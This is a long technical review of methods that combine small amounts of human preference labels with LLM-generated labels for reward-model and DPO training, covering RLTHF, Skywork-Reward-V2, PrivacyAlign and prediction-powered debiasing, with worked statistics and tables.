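The main weakness of the experiment is the source of its human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the correct answers in all their experiments and used them as the "human" corrections in RLTHF.

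They did this because RLTHF deliberately picks difficult pairs, which hurried annotators are most likely to get wrong. Flipping labels also produced better models. In the same DPO test, models trained on the original human labels scored 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% after flipping.

However, a developer who has paid for only 6% of the labels can't clean them this way, because the cleaning model was trained on all 161,000. The 6% therefore carried information from the other 94%. The cleaning also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, since it changed exactly the ones that a reward model flagged as inconsistent. The accuracy of nearly 90% is therefore probably higher than it would be with labels from real annotators.

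*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) puts agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF at about 63%. If their errors are independent, each annotator is right about 75% of the time. Suppose the procedure sends people 1,000 suspect pairs, of which GPT-4o labelled 400 correctly.

| Accuracy of the people | Right labels afterwards | Net corrections | Wrong entries after repeating each label four times |
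|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 75% | 750 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 600 | 200 | 1,600 |

The experiment corresponds to the first row. Real annotators could do worse than 75%, because suspect pairs are harder than average, and repetition would amplify their mistakes. The researchers reply that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to label, which is plausible. A developer could also spend some of the savings on experts or on several labels per pair, but the study doesn't test either option.

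There is also evidence that removing pairs with suspect labels works better than flipping the labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of them, like the cleaning step in the RLTHF study, trains reward models on a dataset and looks for labels that conflict with the models' predictions. On HH-RLHF, the model trained after removing those pairs matched or beat one trained on the uncleaned data on 68% of test prompts, compared with 52% for flipping the labels. Flipping did slightly better on UltraFeedback, but removal was usually better across the four datasets.

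Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that the prompt was often the problem. Some users had only greeted the model, while others had asked for product descriptions without naming any products. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, so reversing the label doesn't make the pair useful. RLTHF flips labels only in the most extreme cases during its rounds, which should limit the damage, but the cleaning of its reference labels wasn't restricted this way.

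### Keeping only the confident labels

A developer could also drop the doubtful pairs instead of having people check them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a very small language model on human labels for 30% of the pairs. This weak annotator then labelled the remaining 70%. They measured its confidence on each pair as the difference between the scores it gave the two responses.

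In one version, the researchers kept only the 30% of pairs on which the weak annotator was most confident. In another, they kept all the pairs but gave each a weight:

weight = 2 × (probability that the chosen response is better − 0.5)

If the weak annotator is undecided on a pair, the probability is 50% and the weight is 0, so the pair has no effect on training. A probability of 73% gives a weight of 0.46, and 95% gives 0.90. This formula gives less weight to doubtful machine labels, while RLTHF gives extra weight to human labels by repeating them.

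The researchers used these labels to train larger models with DPO. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses. The table shows how often these responses scored higher than the starting model's on HH-RLHF. The weak annotators had 125 million parameters in the OPT-1.3B experiments and 500 million in the Qwen2.5-7B experiments.

| Labels on the remaining pairs | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
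|---|---|---|
| Human | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Weak annotator, all pairs | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Weak annotator, most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Weak annotator, all pairs weighted | 69.9% | 75.2% |

The weak annotators matched the human labels on only about 62% to 64% of pairs, yet their labels appear to do better than human ones. Elsewhere in the paper, though, what seems to be the same human baseline scores 71.5% for OPT-1.3B and 71.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Against these figures, keeping the confident 30% does worse than human labels for OPT and about the same for Qwen, while weighting still helps Qwen but not OPT. Afzali and colleagues don't explain the difference.

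The RLTHF paper also reports no test that uses human labels on the same confident 30% of pairs. Without that test, it is unclear whether the gain from filtering comes from better labels or from easier pairs, on which human labels might have worked just as well.

### Whether the scoring favours filtering

The score for HH-RLHF came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI labels. The weak annotator is also a reward model, trained with the same Bradley–Terry formula. If both overvalue a feature such as length, filtering by the weak annotator's confidence would favour pairs where that feature differs most. The finished model would then learn to produce more of that feature, and the scoring model would score its outputs higher.

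The weak annotator was sometimes highly confident when neither response was clearly better. When a user wanted to get away with not paying taxes, it preferred, with a weight of 0.9999, the reply "You can download it from your browser" over one that gave a web address, although neither dealt with the request. Its low confidence could be sensible, as in a pair where both responses were "You're welcome."

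The scores for models trained on human labels and those trained on machine labels may also use different baselines, because the starting models had learned to imitate the responses that each set of labels marked as better. A trained model can then look better than another because its starting model was worse.

GPT-4's judgments provide some independent support for the weighted version. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the larger OPT-13B's responses to the starting model's 51.9% of the time after training on weighted labels, compared with 43.9% after training on human labels. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 79.7% and 75.9%. The advantage is thus unlikely to be just a quirk of one scoring model. But this test didn't include the filtered version, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences. Human ratings would be better evidence, but the paper has none for the finished models.

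Galatolo and Beloucif did ask people, and their results are less favourable to machine labels. They used 500 human labels to train a simple model that predicts preferences from a language model's internal activations, then used it to label 50,000 pairs. On HH-RLHF, its labels were right about 57% to 62% of the time, close to the accuracy of the weak annotators. After DPO on these labels, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 32% of comparisons with a model trained on all the original labels and lost 66%. An LLM judged these comparisons, but in a smaller test, four people who rated 250 response pairs also found that DPO did worse with the machine labels.

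The machine labels were still useful when human labels were scarce. For four of five models, training on them beat training directly on the same 500 human labels, but the advantage disappeared once the comparison model had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. DPO also worked better with the machine labels when the researchers adjusted it to allow for some being wrong. With this change, their smallest model lost to the fully human-labelled version 33% of the time, down from 63%.

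A weak annotator also becomes less reliable when the responses differ from those it learned from. Afzali and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed set of older responses, then used it to label quite different ones that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote during training. The trained Qwen model beat its starting point on 55.1% of HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 85.3% when a separate reward model supplied the labels. RLTHF's final reward model could have the same problem if a developer used it for reinforcement learning instead of for labelling existing pairs.

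## Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels guide LLM judges at scale

In RLTHF, a human label corrected one suspect pair and then became part of the training data. A human label can also serve as an example that shows an LLM judge how to label similar pairs. In July 2025, researchers at Skywork AI used human labels this way to sort 40 million preference pairs, far more than people could read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the method, and a version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

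The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contain text written by language models. Each pair already had a label of uncertain quality. The researchers set aside 14 million pairs and trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on the remaining 26 million.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That works out to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the collection.

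### How the reward model's errors choose the next pairs

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, LLMs began by noting the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a good response needed, and how to judge it. People used these notes to verify some of the pairs, producing what the researchers call gold labels. LLM judges supplied the silver labels.

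In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. They then searched the unverified pairs for ones that resembled its mistakes. The number of similar pairs to fetch, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the response people had chosen:

k = 8 if p is 0.5 or less

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

If the model picks the wrong response, the search fetches 8 similar pairs. If the model gives the right response a probability of 0.7, the search fetches 3 pairs (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up). At a probability of 0.95, it fetches one.

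Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 gold pairs wrong and gives the right response a probability of 0.9 on the other 800. The 200 errors bring in 1,600 new pairs and the 800 correct answers bring in another 800, so a fifth of the gold pairs determine two thirds of the next batch.

LLM judges then label the new pairs. For each one, a second search finds similar gold pairs, and the prompt includes up to eight of them. Each judge answers several times, and the researchers combine the answers, first within each judge and then across judges.

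This could correct a bias that RLTHF would miss. If the judges always prefer longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference and fail on gold pairs where people chose the shorter answer. The search then fetches more pairs like those, and the judges get human-labelled examples in which the shorter answer won. This works only if people have correctly labelled some pairs of that kind.

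### Filtering the remaining pairs without people

The second stage handled the remaining roughly 39 million pairs automatically. The researchers trained another reward model on gold labels alone, as a stand-in for human judgment. They kept a pair if its original label matched the preference of this gold model and that of either the best first-stage reward model or the LLM judges. The judges again saw gold examples, but they had to examine only the pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the label.

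In an experimental version, the researchers also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the training data. They had people check samples of the kept and reversed pairs. The table shows how often people agreed with the decision to keep or reverse, by which reward models did the filtering.

| Filter | Kept labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
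| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

The two older models together did no better than the stronger one alone, which scored 72% and 61%. This is consistent with the two models making the same mistakes. The gold model alone came close to the full filter, so most of the improvement over the older models seems to come from the human-verified labels.

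The paper gives no sample sizes for this check. If the rates hold for the whole collection, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million kept labels and agree with only about 59% of the original 40 million. Labels that poor would explain why adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved a reward model. By contrast, 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

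### What the human labels added

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately, but only for the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. They judged each change by the reward model's average score on several benchmarks.

Filtering the new pairs with LLM judges alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the judges' prompts added 0.9 points over plain LLM labelling. If all three figures share a baseline, the examples closed about 40% of the gap between LLM and human labels at very little extra cost.

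A second experiment tested what annotators needed to label well. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Giving them the LLM-written notes too raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and LLM tools raised it to 3.2.

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling could be noise. The 3.2-point gain is too large to explain that way, but what appears to be the same full procedure had added only 2.3 points in the first experiment. That 0.9-point difference is as large as the whole gain from showing human examples to the judges, which came from a single round.

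A longer comparison gives better evidence that human annotators made a difference. The researchers repeated all eight rounds with the reward model and LLM judges doing the filtering, without human labels or examples. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Version | Start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Without it | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
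| With human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| Without it, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points by the end, or 8.5 with the reversed labels. Reversing labels hardly helped without human guidance but helped a lot with it. Yeh and Li had found that removing suspect pairs usually works better than reversing their labels. The two results are consistent if reversing helps only when the filter is accurate enough.

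This comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples in the judges' prompts, because the guided version also trained on the gold labels. The unguided version had some human help too, since it reused pairs the search chose using errors on gold labels.

The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with some stronger ones added near the end. The researchers could not afford to run the best reasoning models on so many pairs. Current judges would probably add more than 0.1 points on their own and may depend less on human examples.

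### What the benchmark scores can show

The best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open reward model. On 16,000 pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena users, the new model scored 77.3, the older one 64.2 and GPT-4o 67.7.

A panel of all the LLMs used in the project averaged 86.0, almost the same as the small reward model. The panel was better at questions with a checkable answer (87.8 against 80.0 on JudgeBench), while the reward model was slightly better on the Chatbot Arena pairs (77.3 against 75.7). The reward model is therefore about as good as a panel of much larger models and needs far less compute, which matters when reinforcement learning requires millions of scores.

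The researchers acknowledge that most of these benchmarks have synthetic or automatically generated labels. A reward model trained mostly on LLM labels could score well on them by sharing the LLMs' preferences. They therefore also used an internal set of human labels, which their model matched 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. This is more direct evidence, although the labellers followed the project's own rules and would naturally favour a model trained under them.

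Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork had to remove 4,957 pairs from an earlier dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench. That dataset later supplied the starting pairs for this project. For the new collection, the researchers removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. This filter catches copies but can miss paraphrases.

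In a comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model had the highest average across three benchmarks, at 90.3, but scored 64.1 on following precise instructions, compared with 81.9 for a judge that worked from written criteria. Still, in mid-2026 *Skill-RM* (2026) listed the 8-billion-parameter model as the strongest of the reward models that output a single score, based on Skywork's published figures.

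The researchers also used the reward model for its intended purpose, reinforcement learning. A Llama model trained with it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A Qwen model averaged 52.3 with the new reward model and 49.0 with the older one. LLM judges score these benchmarks, so the results again reflect LLM judgments more than human preferences.

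### How human a gold label is

Annotators could consult search engines and leading LLMs, but they were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model. They had to search the web for factual claims, and for code they had an LLM run the program. The annotators were responsible for the final choice, and the researchers count the result as human annotation.

LLMs often judged responses before an annotator read them. To save time, the researchers had LLMs mark individual responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, seeing an AI's verdict led people to accept its mistakes. The Skywork paper does not report how often annotators overruled a model, which would be the best measure of how much the annotators contributed. Some labels took only 10 seconds, which is enough time to judge an easy pair but not to check a long answer.

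The researchers compared several ways of labelling with the original gold labels:

| Who labelled | Match on objective pairs | Match on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The paper takes this as evidence that combining people and LLMs works better than using either alone. But people made the gold labels with help from LLMs, which gives any method that uses LLMs an advantage. Unaided people disagreed with the gold labels on 19% of objective pairs. They may have been wrong, or the gold labels may have repeated a model's mistake.

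If annotators repeatedly accepted the same wrong verdict from an LLM, the mistake would be hard to find later, because it would be counted as correct at every step that relies on the gold labels. The pipeline uses these labels to test the reward model, choose the next pairs, give the judges examples and train the gold model that filters the other 39 million pairs.

LLM help is easiest to justify for mathematics and code, where the researchers found LLMs more efficient and reliable than their human annotators. For matters of taste, the annotators had to follow LLM-written notes on what a good response needed instead of just stating their own preference. The researchers acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

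Skywork-Reward-V2 also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which an annotator couldn't decide. Creative writing made up only 4.1% of the data. Human effort therefore went mainly to the kind of pair LLM judges already handle best.

### Annotators who use chatbots covertly

Skywork knew that its annotators were using LLMs, but other projects may pay for human judgment and unknowingly receive an LLM's. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

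Summarising is an obvious job for a chatbot, so this figure is weak evidence about other tasks. The platform also makes a large difference. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for LLM use. They relied on participants' admissions and on signs such as copying a question and pasting in a long answer, without proof in individual cases. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

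Of the flagged participants, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Leading chatbots answer that question easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much thought. If annotators also do this in preference work, they could submit a careless choice with a chatbot-written explanation.

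Simple countermeasures had mixed results. When the researchers asked people on Prolific not to use AI, detected use fell from four people in 50 to none, but the drop could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered estimated AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

The newest and largest measurement is more reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them by time with 712,930 tasks the workers had done. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of tasks, with no increase over more than three years. This estimate could be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers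 didn't have. But including only regular ChatGPT users biases it upward.

Although AI use was rare, 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. About half of the cases involved fixed-format answers such as choices and ratings, the same format as a preference label. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted tasks, including all 60 reviewed tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

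The effect on preference data depends on how many labels each person supplies. One habitual chatbot user hardly matters in a study with hundreds of raters, but could supply 5% of the labels if 20 people label the entire dataset.

Copied labels also inflate an LLM judge's measured agreement with people. If a judge agrees with people's own choices on 65% of pairs, but 20% of the "human" labels are copies of that judge's answers, the measured agreement rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 100% = 72%. If only 1% are copies, as in Sehgal and colleagues' sample, the rate is 65.4%.

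### PrivacyAlign: human labels in the prompt or in the weights

Skywork put human labels in the judges' prompts and also trained a reward model on them, but it did not compare the two methods. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *PrivacyAlign*, which studies what an AI agent should disclose when it writes a message for someone. People's expectations partly define the right answer to that question.

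In one test case, a user asked for an email requesting a $12,500 grant for a health fair, with budget figures taken from the organisation's bank records. GPT-5.5 included the organisation's checking balance, which the funder didn't need to know. Annotators read two such messages, marked whether each leaked private information or left out something necessary, and said which one they preferred and why. The 599 annotators, recruited through Prolific, made 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs.

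Annotators gave their own answer before receiving any AI help. The help was a list of the information in each message, without any verdict, and annotators could change their answer after seeing it. This order guards against over-reliance on the AI better than Skywork's, in which the model had often judged the responses before the annotator read them.

Tamber and colleagues used the annotations to train three small models in two ways. In the first, an LLM judge compared the model's new messages and was given the human annotations on the two original messages for the same prompt. In the second, a reward model trained on the annotations scored new messages without having the annotations in its input. The judge and the reward model both started as copies of the model being trained, so neither method relied on a stronger model.

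The table shows the share of messages on 200 test prompts that neither leaked private information nor left out anything necessary.

| Model | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge shown annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Showing the annotations to the judge worked better for all three models. The 1.5-point lead for Qwen3-4B could easily be chance, but when the instructions also told the models to protect privacy, this method led by 9 to 11 points every time. Without the annotations, rewards from the same untrained judge made the models worse.

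The reward model's main fault was that it trained the models to withhold too much. With Qwen3-4B, the share of messages that left out something necessary rose from 49.4% to 60.1%, compared with 51.9% under the judge. The researchers had trained the reward model on preferences and leak labels, but not on the omission labels, which they considered too sparse, or on the written reasons. The judge had all of this information, so its advantage may come from the extra information as much as from having it in the prompt.

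The scoring could also favour the judge's method, because the two LLMs that graded the test messages read human annotations much as the judge does. Annotations raised the average agreement between two such graders on leaks from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71. In a separate test on 60 messages labelled by the researchers, annotations on the other message in the pair raised the graders' agreement with those labels only from 0.45 to 0.54. The two tests used different messages, but the gap suggests that reading the same human comments can increase judges' agreement with one another more than their accuracy.

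PrivacyAlign's judge needs human annotations on every prompt used in training, which is feasible for 1,150 prompts but not for 40 million. Skywork's judges used labels from similar prompts, so one gold label could guide many decisions. Neither team measured how much less a label helps when it comes from a different prompt.

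## Debiased preference optimization: a small human sample corrects many AI labels

RLTHF used human labels to find wrong AI labels, and Skywork used human labels to guide the judges. A developer can also leave the AI labels unchanged and correct only their average, which doesn't require working out which labels are wrong. People label a small random sample of the pairs that the AI has labelled, and the average difference between the two sets of labels estimates the AI's bias.

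### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer model A's responses to model B's. An LLM judge compares 10,000 pairs and prefers A in 60% of them. On another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer A in 55%. The judge overstates A's win rate by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is

60% + (55% − 61%) = 54%

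The corrected figure is one percentage point below the figure from the human labels alone. The judge chose A in 61% of the 500 pairs but 60% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 500 happened to favour A slightly. The correction adjusts for this.

Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference since 2023, but *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* traces the idea back to survey research of the 1970s. With a random human sample, the estimate has no bias however poor the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the precision:

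variance = Var(AI label) / N + Var(human label − AI label) / n

Here N is the number of pairs with only an AI label, and n is the number with both labels. Human labels alone would give a variance of Var(human label) / n. When N is large, the first term is close to zero, so adding AI labels reduces the variance if the difference between the two labels varies less than the human labels do.

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the human labels have a variance of 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25. The difference between the human and judge labels is 0 where they agree and 1 or −1 where they don't, so its variance is close to the disagreement rate. In this example, the correction improves on 500 human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 76% of pairs. PaLM 2's agreement on Google's summaries was slightly above that threshold, at 78%, while the DSArena judges'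 was below it, at about 67%.

A developer can avoid making things worse by giving the AI labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the N pairs − AI average on the n pairs)

A λ of 1 gives the plain correction, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the two AI averages differ only by chance. The table shows how many human labels alone would give an estimate as precise as 500 human labels combined with 10,000 AI labels.

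| Judge's agreement with people | Plain correction | Best λ | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,150 | 0.78 | about 1,290 |
| 80% | about 600 | 0.58 | about 760 |
| 70% | about 400 | 0.38 | about 590 |

At 70% agreement between AI and human labels, the plain correction with 500 human labels is only as precise as using about 400 human labels alone. The best weight raises that equivalent to about 590, a modest gain from adding 10,000 AI labels.

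*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar result for product search. It estimates how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Thirty human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have achieved. The judging cost $946, but most of that spending added little precision, because 3,000 AI-judged queries worked almost as well as 60,000. Once the AI-judged sample is large, only more human labels or a better judge can make the estimate more precise.

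The correction can still help choose between versions of a system. In a live search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments to rank three versions, and a test on real customers confirmed the ranking. The AI judgments alone could not distinguish the versions, because the AI judge overrated all three by similar amounts.

### GPT-5.2 on Arena votes

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, tried the method on preference pairs. They started with about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and removed the ties, which left 39,716. GPT-5.2 chose the same response as the voter in 68.34% of them.

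The researchers then estimated how often one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, beat its opponents. It had won 76.0% of its 5,360 comparisons, and on these GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters 72.05% of the time. A judge that always chose GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed with them 76% of the time, but it would contribute nothing to the estimate because its label would never vary. A judge's usefulness here depends on the correlation between its labels and the voters', which for GPT-5.2 was only 0.18.

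With unlimited AI labels and the best λ, the correction removes a share of the variance equal to the square of this correlation, here about 3%. Five hundred human labels would then be as informative as about 517 without the correction. The plain correction would be much worse than ignoring GPT-5.2, since its variance would be at least 50% higher than that of the human labels alone. In the experiment, the weighted version indeed improved results only marginally.

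A judge's labels may agree with people's preferences on one kind of prompt and oppose them on another, and the two effects can cancel in the overall correlation. Xu and Sun's remedy, filtered prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's labels only on prompts where they help and sets the judge's contribution to zero elsewhere. Applying the same filter to both samples keeps the estimate unbiased.

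To build the filter, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the text of the prompt and responses whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the voter. They drew 1,000 random samples for each combination of 100 to 500 human labels and 1,000 or 2,000 AI labels. The filtered estimate had a clearly lower average error than the estimate from human labels alone or either unfiltered correction. But the classifier also has to learn from human labels, so a developer who can afford only 100 has little data to train it on.

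### From a win rate to a training loss

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same correction to DPO. For each pair, DPO computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label. The average loss over AI labels is biased for the same reason as the judge's 60% win rate. Debiased direct preference optimization (DB-DPO) therefore minimises

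loss = average loss on the N AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the n human-labelled pairs

The first average is the ordinary DPO loss on AI labels. The second estimates how much the AI labels distort that loss, using pairs that have both human and AI labels. The weight w adjusts for differences in how the responses were written, and is 1 if all the responses came from the same model.

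When the person and the judge agree, the two losses inside the brackets are equal and the pair contributes nothing. Suppose instead that the judge prefers A, the person prefers B, and the model scores A 1 point higher than B, which gives A a 73% probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 with the judge's label and 1.31 with the person's. The difference is −1, so subtracting it adds 1 to the total loss, and training can reduce the total by lowering A's score relative to B's.

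This push is exactly large enough to replace the judge's label. As in any Bradley–Terry training, an AI label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27. The correction pushes it down with a force of 1, which leaves a net downward force of 0.73, the same as a human label for B would have produced.

With 10,000 AI labels and 500 human ones, each disagreement counts 20 times as much as a single AI label, because it represents similar mistakes on pairs that no person has labeled. In the earlier example of the two summaries, people chose the better one 80% of the time and the judge chose it 30% of the time, and 3,000 AI labels in an unweighted mixture were enough to reverse the reward model's preference. With the correction, the share favoring the better summary is 30% + (80% − 30%) = 80%, and the score gap stays at 1.39 however many AI labels the developer adds.

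The formula has a weakness when the human sample is small and the model is large. The push on a disputed pair stays just as strong even when the gap already heavily favours the person's choice. A model that memorised the disputed pairs could therefore keep lowering its loss without learning anything about other pairs. The researchers trained for a single pass through the data, which probably limited this.

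### When the responses come from different models

A developer might take human labels from an existing public dataset and collect AI labels for new responses from the current model. If the old responses are mostly short and the new ones mostly long, the AI judge's average error on the old pairs poorly predicts its error on the new ones.

DB-DPO handles this by giving more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the new ones. The weight is

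w = (p₁ / q₁) × (p₂ / q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the new model would write the two responses, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the old source would. If the new model is twice as likely to write the first response and 1.5 times as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 3.

The old source's probabilities are often unknown, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of response and calculated the weights from its confidence. They kept every weight between 0.8 and 1.25, so the pair in the example would count 1.25 times instead of three. These limits prevent a few unusual pairs from dominating the correction, but they leave some of the mismatch uncorrected. In the summary experiment, the weights raised DB-DPO's win rate by about half a point, well within the margin of error.

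### How DIPO differs

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which implies a huge score gap when people almost always prefer the same response. Training to fit that gap may push the model far from its starting point despite the penalty for doing so. Debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO) uses no scores and directly maximises the probability that people prefer the model's response to one from the starting model, minus the same penalty.

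That probability is a win rate, so DIPO can correct it in almost the same way as the 60% in the first example. At each step, the model in training writes new responses, and the judge compares them with responses from the starting model. DIPO then estimates the judge's bias from the human-labelled pairs, reweighted to resemble what the model currently writes, and subtracts it. Because new responses must be written and judged throughout training, DIPO needs considerably more computation than DB-DPO, which works from a fixed dataset.

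The researchers prove that, for a fixed model, DIPO's estimate of the win rate can be as precise as that of any method whose bias vanishes as the sample grows. The proof assumes a sufficiently accurate judge and many more AI labels than human ones. It doesn't establish that DIPO is the best way to train a model.

A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win rate that uses only the human-labelled pairs, which gives those labels more influence.

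### Experiments with simulated people

An early version of the paper made its "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the correct ones. That tests random error, but the method is meant for systematic error. The December 2026 revision uses deliberately biased judges. In the task of writing positive film reviews, the judge chose whichever review came first unless one was much more positive. For summaries of Reddit posts, it chose the longer one if the difference exceeded 4.5 words. In dialogue, it favoured text it could easily have written itself. These judges matched the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs.

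The target labels came from models rather than people. A sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue. For summaries, 20% of the 14,764 pairs had a target label. The table compares DB-DPO with DPO trained on an unweighted mixture of target and AI labels, and with DPO trained on target labels for every pair. It reports win rates against the starting model for film reviews, and against the datasets' reference responses for summaries and dialogue.

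| Task and scorer | Starting model | Unweighted mixture | DB-DPO | Target labels only, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 50.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku 5.5 | 49.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 48.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku 5.5 | 51.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 52.5% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

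DB-DPO beat the mixture in every row and closed about 30% to 55% of the gap to full target labelling. GPT-6 Luna wasn't used in training, so its scores are the better check that the models didn't just learn Haiku's preferences. The dialogue gains are within the margin of error, and the margins don't account for differences between training runs.

The correction also reduced the number of target labels needed. Judged by Haiku, DB-DPO with target labels on 10% of the summary pairs (73.4%) did slightly better than the mixture with 30% (72.5%). GPT-6 Luna scored the two about equally. With target labels on 5% of pairs, DB-DPO led the mixture by 2.4 points when judged by Haiku and by 0.4 when judged by GPT-6 Luna.

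DIPO was less reliable. On summaries, it beat its own unweighted mixture by 4.3 points with Haiku as the scorer, but not with GPT-6 Luna. With target labels on 30% of pairs, it scored 63.5% with GPT-6 Luna, more than five points below the mixture. DIPO+ did much better, reaching 86.8% on film reviews, compared with 73.5% for DIPO, and 75.8% on summaries scored by Haiku, compared with 69.8% for DIPO.

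DIPO+ differs from DIPO only in relying more heavily on the target labels, so those labels may account for most of the benefit. Training on only the 20% of pairs with target labels, without any AI labels, would test this, but the researchers report no such run. Their results show that correcting biased AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but don't establish whether it is better than leaving them out.

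### ABC-Align: accepting some bias for less noise

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes models trained on the human labels alone. It starts from the problem that an unbiased correction still carries the noise in a small human sample. If the judge is nearly right, its average may be closer to the truth than one corrected with a few hundred people's labels.

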